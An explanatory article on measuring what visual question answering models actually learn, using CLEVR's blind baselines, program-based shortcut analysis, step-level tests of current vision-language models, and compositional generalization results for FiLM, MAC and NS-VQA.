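The last column assumes that half the questions use a description that fits and half use one that doesn't, with every description in each half equally likely. Johnson's earlier version aims for this mixture by adding an equal number of absent descriptions to its list of present ones. "Yes" and "no" are then equally common overall, but a model that says "yes" to descriptions with up to two attributes and "no" to longer ones would be right 71% of the time. The figure for CLEVR as a whole will differ, because its existence questions also involve relations between objects and more of the possible descriptions fit something in larger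 scenes.

A generator could balance the answers separately for each question length, but a model might then guess from some other property of the wording, and each further subdivision leaves fewer questions to choose from. Guessing from the wording alone would fall to chance accuracy only if the generator balanced the answers to each exact wording, which requires asking the same question about several scenes with different answers. VQA v2 did this with pairs of photographs. CLEVR instead uses many different questions, so most of its wordings appear with only one image.

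This also makes it impossible to calculate the best blind accuracy directly from the data. If a wording occurs only once, its one recorded answer has a share of 100%, so the question would count as perfectly predictable. Researchers instead train a blind model, which has to learn patterns that carry over between questions, and test it on new questions. Its score is a lower bound on the best blind accuracy, since a better model might find more patterns.

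### What blind models scored on CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues used two blind baselines. One always gives the most common training answer for each question type, and the other is an LSTM trained on the questions and answers without the images. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) lists the exact scores. The "even guess" column below shows the score a model would get by guessing if all valid answers to a question type were equally likely.

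| Question type | Even guess | Most common answer | Question-only LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Colour | 12.5 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| Material | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Shape | 33.3 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Same attribute? (four types) | 50.0 | 50.2–52.5 | 49.7–52.5 |
| Existence | 50.0 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| Count | 9.1 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Equal number? | 50.0 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| Less than? | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.2 |
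| More than? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 71.7 |
| All questions | about 35 | 42.1 | 47.0 |

Removing hints worked for questions about an object's attributes and for comparisons of two objects' attributes, which together make up about half the dataset. On these questions, the LSTM does no better than always giving the most common answer, and both score close to chance. Much of this balance comes from choosing attributes at random. The generator picks all eight colours with equal probability, so it can keep the answers to colour questions nearly even without rejecting many questions.

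Even here the LSTM's score is only a lower bound on how well answers can be guessed from the question alone. For example, the question "What color is the large cylinder left of the blue cylinder?" is valid only if the scene has exactly one blue cylinder. The large cylinder therefore can't be blue, and a guesser who noticed this would be right one time in seven instead of one in eight. The LSTM's 12.2% on colour questions shows no benefit from this hint, although questions of that form may be too rare to affect the average much.

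Common answers still help on counting questions. Always giving the most common count is right 34.6% of the time, close to the 33.6% that always answering "1" would score in the family from GitHub. Counting questions make up about a quarter of the dataset and account for nearly all of the seven-point overall gap between guessing evenly and giving the most common answer.

The LSTM's further gain of about five points comes from questions about existence, counting and number comparison. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it gains on existence questions because those with more filters are more likely to have the answer "no", as the five-object scene illustrates. They suggest a similar reason for comparisons of two groups, since a group's size may depend on the length of its description. If a question asks whether there are fewer small blue metal cubes than red things, "yes" is a good guess.

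Another of their results fits this explanation. One model received the image but averaged the question's word vectors, which discards the word order needed to tell which words describe which group. It did no better than chance at comparing numbers, whereas the blind LSTM, which processes the words in order, scored above 70% on "less than" and "more than".

These figures are a better baseline than chance for judging models that see the image. An LSTM combined with image features and spatial attention (a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of the image) scored 74.9% on "less than" questions. That is well above the 50% expected by chance but less than two points above the same kind of network without the image, so it is weak evidence that the model can count and compare. On "equal number" questions, the model with attention scored 56.8%, which is lower than the blind LSTM.

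A blind score is also hard to interpret without knowing what guessing without hints would score. The blind LSTM scores 47.0% on CLEVR, but many of the questions have only two possible answers, and guessing evenly among each question's possible answers already scores about 35%. The hints that the LSTM found therefore add about 12 points. A blind LSTM scored slightly higher on VQA v1, at 50.39%, but VQA v1 has a far larger variety of answers, so guessing evenly would score considerably less there.

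### Blind tests of current benchmarks

Researchers can use a current vision-language model as a blind baseline by withholding the picture. These models suit the purpose in one respect, because they know a great deal and need no training on the benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues did this with 18 widely used benchmarks, asking five models each question eight times. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, kept only the correct answer and one wrong answer for each, and tested 20 models. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 tasks about things that people infer at a glance from an image or video, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected questions about 540 images from 21 existing datasets and tested six of the smaller open-weight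 models without the images.

| Benchmark | How the model answers | Score without the image |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | multiple choice | 66.7% |
| MMMU (college-level exam questions) | mostly multiple choice | 51.2% |
| HumanVQA | two options | 49–60% |
| Singla and colleagues' original questions | free text | 5–9% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | free text | 6.6% |

The answer format explains part of the spread. HumanVQA questions have two options, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Without the image, hints raised the scores of the models that Kang and colleagues tested by at most ten points above that. With the image, the same models scored between 57% and 94%.

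Guo and colleagues asked for free-form answers so that models could not work by elimination. GPT-6-astra, the best of the 25 models they tested, scored 6.6% without the images and videos and 53.6% with them. Without them, it passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts, when it should have passed about 34 every time if it had known the answers to 6.6% of the tasks. Its successes were also mostly on questions with two possible answers, so nearly all of the 6.6% must be luck.

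Luck can't explain a blind score of 66.7% on AI2D. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to world knowledge and to questions and options that give away the answer. They removed every question that the blind models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This eliminated 9,465 of 23,250 questions, or 40.7%.

The scores of 51.2% on MMMU and 47.0% on CLEVR can't be used to compare how strong the two benchmarks' hints are. CLEVR's blind LSTM had trained on almost 700,000 questions from the same generator, while the models in the table had no training on the benchmarks they were tested on. These models could use what they already knew, but they could not learn that long descriptions tend to mean "no".

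Brown and colleagues measured how much difference such training makes. They split each benchmark's test questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every part. The scores below are percentages. For multiple-choice questions, they are the average probability that the model gave to the correct option.

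| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains are the ones whose questions come from templates. Before training, the model's score without visual input was about as low on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Training then raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4. Training added nothing on MMMU, although GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge that models already have, whereas VSI-Bench has statistical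 patterns that a model must first learn.

CLEVR's remaining hints are also statistical patterns. A vision-language model that hasn't been trained on CLEVR would probably miss most of them in a blind test, so its score would understate how much they reveal about the answers. For a model that has been trained on CLEVR's questions, the LSTM's 47.0% is the more relevant comparison.

Training on generated questions can teach a model hints to the answers very efficiently. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the video.

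They also tried to repair VSI-Bench by deleting predictable questions. Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, which lowered the fine-tuned model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0% and its score with video from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two, a rough measure of how much the video contributes, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, which changes what the benchmark tests. A generator can avoid some of this damage by replacing the questions it rejects.

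### Hints that a blind model cannot find

A high blind score shows that a model could do well without the image, but it doesn't show that a model given the image ignores it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study edited the context so that models without it would answer wrongly. Models that could read the context mostly got these cases right, even though their training data contained hints that would have let them ignore it.

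A low blind score shows only that one particular model found few hints in the text. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting pairs of code words in pairs of sentences, one word in each sentence, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model that read just one of the sentences could do no better than chance, even though a model that read both could get every answer right without understanding the sentences.

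The same could happen with images. Suppose a generator used "cube" and "block" at random and drew scenes on light or dark ground. A flaw in the code made the answer "yes" whenever "cube" went with light ground or "block" with dark ground, and "no" otherwise. A model given only the question would score 50%, and so would a model given only the image. A model given both could score 100% by checking one word and the brightness of the ground, without looking at any object.

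Feng and colleagues found a milder hint of this sort in SNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70.10%. When they added the last noun of the first sentence, which a person would find useless, the score rose to 74.6%. The model could therefore solve 15% of the cases that had seemed to require the whole first sentence.

They also warn against using blind models as a filter. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about how a situation continues, used wrong answers that had fooled a set of weaker models, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger language model that read the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Deleting the questions that today's blind models can answer may likewise produce a test that is just hard enough to defeat those models.

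CLEVR's images also contain shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues found that a model can answer some questions about whether one object is in front of another just by checking which half of the picture an object is in. Blind baselines can't reveal this shortcut because they don't see the images.

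## What do the labels on each reasoning step reveal about a model?

Every CLEVR question comes with its program, which researchers can use to find shortcuts that blind baselines miss, such as checking which half of the picture an object is in. They can group questions by required operation and see where a model's accuracy drops. They can also remove or change an operation in a question's program and run it again. If the answer stays the same, a model could have answered the question correctly without that operation.

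### Grouping questions by program

Johnson and colleagues used the programs to compare six models. The strongest, CNN+LSTM+SA (the attention model for short), combines an LSTM that reads the question with spatial attention over a 14 by 14 grid of image features.

The simplest way to group questions is by their final operation, which determines the kind of answer. The scores below, in percent, come from the 2017 paper in which Johnson and colleagues retrained the attention model.

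| Final operation | Attention model | Blind LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute (four types) | 83.3–90.1 | 12.2–50.8 | 94–97 |
| Existence | 68.4 | 61.8 | 96.6 |
| Count | 57.5 | 42.5 | 86.7 |
| Compare two numbers (three types) | 56.8–74.9 | 63.0–73.2 | 79–91 |
| Compare two attributes (four types) | 49.7–55.5 | 49.7–52.5 | 94–98 |

The attention model can usually name an object's size, colour, material or shape, but it does little better than chance on questions about whether two objects share one of these attributes.

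The programs also record which relations a question uses. "What color is the cube right of the sphere?" uses a spatial relation, while "What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?" uses a same-attribute relation. On attribute queries with a single relation, the attention model scored 93% when the relation was spatial and 78% when it was same-attribute.

Programs also differ in shape, with some forming chains and others forming trees, where two branches meet in an `AND`. On attribute queries with two spatial relations, the attention model scored 92% on chains and 74% on trees. On counting questions, it scored 55% on chains, compared with 49% for the blind LSTM, but no model beat the blind LSTM on trees.

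Johnson and colleagues attributed these results to the models' lack of short-term memory, because comparing two attributes, matching an attribute and merging two branches all seem to require storing one result while computing another. They suggested adding an explicit memory.

Accuracy on attribute queries was unrelated to the number of operations in a question's program, even though each added operation is another step that can go wrong. Either the models could handle long chains of reasoning, or many of the long questions did not require them.

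### Effective questions

The team looked for each question's effective question, which is the smallest pruned version of its program that still gives the original answer on that scene. The procedure starts from the innermost operation and works outwards. At each operation that takes an object or a set of objects, it replaces everything nested inside with `scene()`, so that the operation receives every object in the picture. It then runs the pruned program.

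Many pruned programs are ill-posed, so the operations need looser rules. `unique` passes on whatever set it receives instead of raising an error. `relate` accepts a set and returns every object that has the relation to at least one member. A query returns the set of values it finds, and the pruned program counts as equivalent only if that set contains only the original answer.

The question about the five-object scene was "What color is the metal cube right of the blue cylinder?" It has nine operations, and the answer is "blue". Pruning it gives these results.

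| What is left of the description | Objects found | Colours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| metal cube right of the blue cylinder | D | blue | 9 |
| metal cube right of the cylinder | D | blue | 8 |
| metal cube right of anything (`unique` still in place) | D | blue | 7 |
| metal cube right of anything | D | blue | 6 |
| metal cube | A, D | red, blue | 5 |
| cube | A, D, E | red, blue, green | 4 |

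The version with six operations is the shortest that still gives only "blue", so the effective question is

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_material(metal, relate(right, scene())))))`

It works because D is the only metal cube to the right of anything. The other metal cube, A, is at the far left. A model could therefore answer correctly without finding the blue cylinder.

The relation is still needed to tell the two metal cubes apart, so the question is not degenerate. The shortcut depends on the scene. If a yellow metal cube stood between A and the cylinder, two metal cubes would be to the right of something, and the effective question would grow from six operations to eight with no change in wording.

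Pruning can also miss shortcuts because it cuts only from the inside, so it never tests the program with only `filter_shape(cube)` removed. D is the only metal object of any shape to the right of another object, so five operations would have been enough.

When Johnson and colleagues sorted the attribute queries by effective length, the error rate of every model rose with it. They left out questions with same-attribute relations, which have at most 10 operations while other questions have up to 20, but found the same pattern when they checked those separately. The models apparently did struggle with long chains of reasoning. Sorting by written length had obscured this because many long questions had short effective versions.

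Some of the rise may occur because more objects partly hide one another in crowded scenes, which makes them harder to see. Questions about crowded scenes also tend to have longer effective versions, because more objects can make a shortcut fail.

### Absolute position

A model can also replace a relation with something easier, such as absolute position. To detect this, Johnson and colleagues changed `relate` so that it ignores the object it receives and returns everything in the corresponding half of the picture. `relate(right)` then returns the objects in the right half, wherever the blue cylinder is. If the program still gives the original answer, the question can be answered from absolute position alone.

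The example also fails to test relative position by this measure. If the cylinder C stands near the middle of the picture, D and E are in the right half and A is in the left. D is then the only metal cube in the right half, so the answer is again "blue". A model can therefore reach "blue" in four ways: by following the program, by choosing the metal cube that has any object to its left, by looking for the metal cube in the right half of the picture, or by mistakenly naming the colour of the cylinder.

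After the team excluded questions that can be answered from absolute position, the attention model did significantly worse on attribute queries with spatial relations. On counting questions with such relations, no model beat the blind LSTM, and on existence questions none beat a baseline that always gives the more common answer. The team concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean.

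This offers another explanation for the 15-point gap between spatial and same-attribute relations. A model can use position in the picture instead of working out "right of", but it has no such shortcut for "the same size as". The shortcut may have made the spatial questions easier, whether or not the model had enough memory for the same-attribute ones.

### Was memory the problem?

The near-chance scores on comparing attributes were the best evidence for the memory explanation, but a small change to the attention model undermined that explanation. In the 2017 version, the attention output goes into a linear layer, which computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the highest. Johnson and colleagues also trained a version that used a small network instead. This version had no added memory, but its scores on the four kinds of attribute comparison rose from 50–55% to 70–72%.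 Its scores on attribute queries fell from 83–90% to 73–85%.

A limit of linear layers probably explains the improvement. Let x be 1 if the first object is large and 0 if it is small, and let y be the same for the second object. A linear layer that receives x and y answers "yes" when

w₁x + w₂y + b > 0.

For the layer to answer "Are they the same size?", this sum must be positive when both objects are small or both are large, so b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. It must be negative when only one is large, so w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both inequalities, so the layer can't compare the sizes even with perfect information about both, although a network with one hidden layer can.

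The query scores allow a rough check. Suppose a model correctly identifies an attribute with two possible values with probability p, and its errors on the two objects are independent. If it compares the values perfectly, its answer will be right when it identifies both values correctly or both incorrectly, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Attribute | Output layer | Query score | Expected comparison score | Actual comparison score |
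|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | linear | 90.1 | 82.2 | 52.1 |
| Size | small network | 85.4 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Material | linear | 89.8 | 81.7 | 49.7 |
| Material | small network | 84.5 | 73.8 | 70.1 |

With the linear layer, accuracy on comparison questions is about 30 points lower than the model's ability to read attributes should allow. The small network reduces this gap to three or four points, which leaves little for missing memory to explain. The calculation assumes that objects are as easy to find in comparison questions as in queries, which may not be quite true.

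It is unclear whether the 2016 attention model also ended in a small network. Its description mentions one, but its comparison scores of about 50% match those of the later linear version. A small network alone was not enough to compare attributes well. A model without attention had one and scored only 53–57% on these comparisons. It identified attributes poorly, scoring 22.4% on colour, so it had little to compare.

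The labels correctly showed that the failure was in comparison questions, but not what caused it, because a program lists the steps of one correct method and a model may use another. For example, the program for "Are there more cubes than spheres?" counts both groups, but one could also pair each cube with a sphere and see which are left over. A model that fails this question may be unable to count, or it may be using a method that doesn't involve counting.

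### Do the steps predict the final answer?

Current vision-language models can answer follow-up questions, so researchers can test each step directly instead of inferring it from the program. If models solve problems step by step, those that answer the sub-questions correctly should usually get the final answer right.

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, found almost no connection between passing sub-questions and answering the final question correctly. They showed six models, including GPT-4o and o1, videos of an object moving towards a goal and asked whether it gets there. Three sub-questions tested whether the model recognised the moving object, the goal, and anything in between that affects the motion, such as a wall with a hole. Two more tested motion and spatial relations. When a model passed all the sub-questions in either group, its accuracy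 on the final question changed by between −3.7 and +11.5 points. GPT-4o passed all five sub-questions in only 20.6% of the cases where its final answer was correct, and the other models did so even less often.

The study concludes that models sometimes answer correctly for the wrong reasons. But most of them got about half of the final questions right, which is what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. Whether a guess is right can't be predicted, so the weak connection mainly shows that these models could not do the final task. The 20.6% figure is also hard to interpret, because if GPT-4o's final answers were pure guesses, it would be the share of all videos on which the model passes five sub-questions.

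Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, designed sub-questions that are more closely tied to the answer. For CLEVR, they combined two counting programs into questions that ask for a sum, a difference or a comparison, such as how many more cubes than red things there are. They then tested each model in three ways on the same question:

- In the extraction test, the model sees the image and reports the two counts.
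- In the solving test, it receives the correct counts without the image and works out the answer.
- In the direct test, it sees the image and answers straight away, with no written reasoning.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, passed both the extraction and the solving test on 17,916 of 33,723 questions, but failed 54.2% of those when answering directly. Molmo2-O-7B passed both tests on 7,014 questions and failed 57.7% of those when answering directly. Molmo's main weakness was extraction, where it scored 20.9%, and failures to combine the steps account for only 17.7% of its errors when answering directly.

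The physics study also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Wang and colleagues gave the model a version of their test that used two values from a chart instead of two counts. Their published tallies allow the results to be compared. The columns show the percentage of the model's final answers that were correct.

| Test | Sub-questions passed | At least one failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics videos, recognising objects | 52.9 | 49.5 | +3.4 |
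| Physics videos, motion and position | 48.0 | 51.7 | −3.7 |
| CLEVR, two counts | 45.8 | 28.1 | +17.7 |
| Charts, two values | 79.5 | 23.5 | +56.0 |

Sub-questions can evidently predict the final answer quite well. On the charts, they contain all the information needed for the final answer, and the model is fairly good at the final task. In the physics videos, a model can recognise every object and still fail to predict whether a rolling cone will fit through a hole.

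However, a model can answer a question correctly without passing its sub-questions. About 35% of Qwen's correct direct answers on CLEVR, and about 73% of Molmo's, came on questions where the model had failed extraction or solving. Some will have been lucky guesses. Others may resemble effective questions, in that the model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer. For example, if a scene has five red things and two cubes, a model that counts only four red things can still answer correctly that there are more red things than cubes.

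The failures to combine steps were also easier to repair than the scores suggest. On the charts, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 65.6% to 90.6% without training when the solving test used the values the model had extracted itself. On CLEVR, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 158,226 questions and final answers, with no steps, and its direct score rose from 37.5% to 93.7%. Training it to write the two counts before the answer gave 95.4%. Some of that gain may come from hints in the generated questions, but a model that improved so much without seeing any steps was probably not missing a basic ability.

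Other studies use different questions to test the parts and the whole. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) gave four models separate tests of colour, quantity, position and partly hidden shapes. The models averaged 87–91% on these tests, but only 58.6% on a question that combined them by asking which side of a picture has more red circles, where guessing gives 50%. Letting the models reason in writing first raised that average to 75.5%. Part of the drop would occur even if the models combined their judgments perfectly. The hidden-shape test asks about one shape, while the combined question requires a judgment about every shape in the picture, so small error rates add up. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the parts and the whole on the same question.

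*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on captions for photographs and found a much smaller loss from combining parts. A model had to prefer "There is a sofa in the image" to the same sentence with "chair", and then make the same choice within a long caption. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, did only a few points worse with the long captions. The two results are compatible because a model reading a long caption must notice one changed word among many, but doesn't need to use one result to work out another.

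### Scoring where the model looks

Another approach is to have the model write out its steps and mark the object each one refers to. Evaluators can then compare these marks with the correct ones, much as they could compare the intermediate results of a CLEVR program.

In *Visual Reasoning Tracer*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models to locate both the answer and the objects they used to reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 26.6% of the intermediate objects in 304 questions and Qwen3-VL-8B found 14.5%, but Qwen located the final object more accurately. A model may have used an object that it omits from its explanation, so a low score on intermediate objects shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the reasoning is.

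In *H-GRPO*, Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each step as a sub-question, an answer and a box around the evidence. Several breakdowns of a question can be valid, so they matched the model's steps to the reference steps in whatever order fitted best. On individual questions, the overlap between the model's boxes and the reference boxes correlated only weakly with whether the final answer was correct (−0.15 to +0.19, depending on the benchmark and the training method). Blanking out the areas that the model had marked lowered its accuracy by 11 to 20 points, so the boxes clearly covered something useful. But hiding the objects that a question asks about would hurt any model that uses the image, whether or not it follows the steps it writes down.

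Writing out reasoning steps can also cause errors. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask itself sub-questions made new errors on simple CLEVR questions that it could already answer in one step, such as one about the colour of a large metal sphere. On 500 questions about photographs, the method corrected 69 of the original model's errors and introduced 42 new ones.

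Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for step scores in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used object detectors and similar tools to check what share of the claims in a model's reasoning matched the video or surroundings it was shown. Across eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, and three benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.83 with how well models maintained their performance in unfamiliar settings. On each benchmark, however, the share of supported claims ranks the eight models in exactly the same order as their ordinary accuracy. The correlation remains at 0.68 after a statistical adjustment for accuracy, but with so few models it is hard to separate good grounding from being a better model overall.

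All these methods rely on what a model writes. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) intervened inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B while it answered questions from GQA, whose photographs come with scene graphs and programs. They erased the model's internal representation of the object named in a program step and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For steps that select an object, the drop was about twice as large on questions the model had answered correctly as on those it had answered wrongly (0.98 against 0.49 on a logarithmic scale), which suggests that the model fails when it doesn't use the object. For steps that follow a relation, the drop was slightly larger on questions it had answered wrongly. Neither difference appeared in a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

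The same study classes two operations, `filter` and `choose`, as driven mostly by language, partly because they keep 66% and 51% of their accuracy when a blank or noisy image replaces the photograph. Accuracy on `choose` falls from 89.4% to about 46%. A question such as "Is the chain black or yellow?" offers two answers, so a model guessing without the picture would score about the same.

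## Did the models that scored above 95 percent learn to reason?

The best version of Johnson and colleagues' 2017 attention model scored 73.2% on CLEVR, while people scored 92.6%. By the end of 2018, four very different systems had passed 95%, and one had reached 99.8%. Researchers then tested such systems on images or questions that differed from the training data in one respect, such as the colours of the cubes, and most scores fell sharply. These results date from 2017 to 2021, so they describe that generation of models and not current vision-language models, which learn from far more than one generated dataset.

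### Four ways to a near-perfect score

Johnson and colleagues built a model that answers a question in much the same way as CLEVR's own code. Its program generator is an LSTM network that turns the question into a functional program, one operation at a time. Its executor is a module network like the one that Andreas and colleagues tested on SHAPES, with a module for each operation in the program. Each module receives one or two grids of numbers and returns another grid, and a final network turns the last grid into an answer. The program generator learns to parse questions, which replaces the ready-made parser and hand-written rules that the SHAPES network relied on.

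The model scored 96.9% when it learned from the programs of all 700,000 training questions. Programs are expensive to write for ordinary questions, so the team also trained the model with fewer of them, in three stages:

1. The program generator learns from a small set of questions and their programs.
2. The executor learns from all the questions and answers, using whatever programs the generator now writes.
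3. Both parts train together on questions and answers alone. The generator tries out different programs, and those that lead to correct answers become more likely.

The model scored 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4% of them.

FiLM, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced, uses no programs. It processes the image in four blocks, each of which produces 128 feature maps, grids that are high where some visual pattern occurs. A second network reads the question and outputs two numbers, γ and β, for each map in each block. The model then replaces every value F in the map with

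γF + β.

If γ is 0, the map no longer responds to anything in the image, and if γ is large, the map outweighs the others. The question changes how the network processes the picture, but no part of the network is designed specifically to filter, relate or count. FiLM scored 97.7%, and a version that made these adjustments only in the first block scored 97.3% on the validation set.

The MAC network in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) falls between these two designs. It is a row of 12 identical cells, each meant to carry out one step. A cell picks out the words in the question that are relevant to its step, looks at the parts of the image that fit those words and the result so far, and updates a memory that it passes to the next cell. For "What color is the metal cube right of the blue cylinder?", one cell could find the cylinder and the next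 could look to the right of it. MAC learns these steps from questions and answers alone, and it scored 98.9%. It also needed less data. When Hudson and Manning trained MAC and other models on a tenth of the questions, MAC scored 85.5% and the others scored between 49.0% and 54.9%.

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, the model with the highest score. NS-VQA reverses CLEVR's generation process. One set of networks finds the objects in the picture and lists their attributes and positions, which recovers most of the scene graph. Another network turns the question into a program. Python code that the team wrote by hand then runs the program on the list. NS-VQA scored 99.8% after training on 270 programs, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families, and then on questions and answers. With two programs from each family it scored 89.5%, and with one, 74.4%.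 The team also generated 4,000 images with fully labeled objects to train the vision networks.

| Question type | People | Program generator and executor | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 96.6 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Count | 86.7 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 99.7 |
| Compare two numbers | 86.5 | 98.7 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Query an attribute | 95.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
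| Compare two attributes | 96.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| All questions | 92.6 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |

NS-VQA scores highest partly because its designers built the most into it by hand. Its score shows that neural networks can recognise CLEVR's objects and translate CLEVR's sentences almost without error, but it isn't evidence about whether a network can learn to count, because Python code does the counting. When Johnson and colleagues released CLEVR, they warned that a hand-crafted system with knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well on the benchmark and still fail elsewhere, and they advised researchers to use CLEVR together with other datasets.

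FiLM's result is more surprising because the model scored 99.1% on attribute comparisons without explicit memory, which Johnson and colleagues had once thought models might need for this task.

### What beating people shows

All four systems beat people on every type of question in the table. The gap is widest on questions that ask whether two groups have the same number of objects, where people scored 79.0% and the program generator and executor scored 98.0%. People probably answered only about 150 questions of this type, out of 5,500 in total, so their score could be off by six or seven points, but that is far less than the 19-point gap.

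The comparison with people is uneven, however. The models had trained on 700,000 questions from the same generator, and people can answer the questions without any such training. People also make mistakes when they count objects in a crowded picture or keep track of a question that can run to more than 40 words. A program that doesn't make these mistakes will beat them, just as it will at long addition. The scores show that the models are more reliable than people on questions from CLEVR's generator, but not whether the models could answer slightly different questions, as people mostly could.

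The remaining errors can look like mistakes a person would make. Hudson and Manning found that most of MAC's errors were off-by-one counts or involved objects largely hidden behind others. Perez and colleagues report that 96.1% of FiLM's counting errors were off by one, and they take this as a sign that the model had learned how numbers relate. But most correct counts in CLEVR are 0, 1 or 2, so many wrong answers would be off by one even if the model had not learned this.

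FiLM also made errors that a person would not. In one scene it correctly counted one gray object and two cyan ones, then answered "yes" when asked whether there were as many gray things as cyan things. It also correctly answered that there were fewer gray things. A person who miscounts will still give answers that agree with the wrong count. FiLM evidently did not use its two counts to answer the comparison question. Perez and colleagues don't report how often this happened. NS-VQA can't give contradictory answers like these if it translates the questions correctly, because its code compares the same counts each time.

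### Did the models follow the steps?

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that they learned to reason. Hudson and Manning plotted which parts of the image each MAC cell attended to. For a question that led from a green ball to a red cylinder and then to a yellow cylinder, the cells attended to the three objects in that order, and the second cell did not attend to other red rubber objects. Perez and colleagues examined a version of FiLM with six blocks, where the pattern they found was clearer. FiLM's adjustments in the first block were similar for questions with similar low-level steps, such as asking for a colour and comparing two colours. In the last block, the adjustments were similar for questions with the same overall purpose, such as comparing. But the MAC plots are only a few chosen examples, and FiLM's adjustments show only that it treats different kinds of question differently,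 which any accurate model must do.

Other experiments show that a model can score high without following the steps in CLEVR's programs. Perez and colleagues built a version of FiLM that could not pass information from one part of the image to another until the end. For "right of the cylinder", a CLEVR program finds the cylinder and then searches to its right. This version could not do that, but it still scored 95.3%. Its image features came from a network trained on photographs, and each cell of those features apparently held enough information about its surroundings for the model to reach that score.

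Even a model that writes out a program can reach the right answer in the wrong way. Yi and colleagues checked the programs from Johnson and colleagues' model and found that, after training on 9,000 programs, it recovered only about half of the correct programs. In some of their examples, it produced a long, wrong program that still led to the right answer. This can happen because many CLEVR questions have shorter versions with the same answer, and training on answers rewards any program that gives the right one. The figure of one half slightly understates the model's accuracy, since two programs can differ in form and mean the same thing. Johnson and colleagues report nearly perfect programs once the generator has about 20,000 examples, so the problem mainly affects versions that scored below 95%.

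### New pairs of colour and shape

Johnson and colleagues designed the first test of this kind, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), together with CLEVR. It consists of two versions of the dataset that differ only in which colours the cubes and cylinders can have.

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
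| Condition B | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

A model trains on condition A and then answers questions about new images from both conditions. Condition A contains every colour and shape in condition B, but not all of the same colour-shape pairs.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model with small network | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Program generator and executor (18,000 programs) | 96.6 | 73.7 |
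| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| NS-VQA, shape from gray-scale images | 99.6 | 98.4 |

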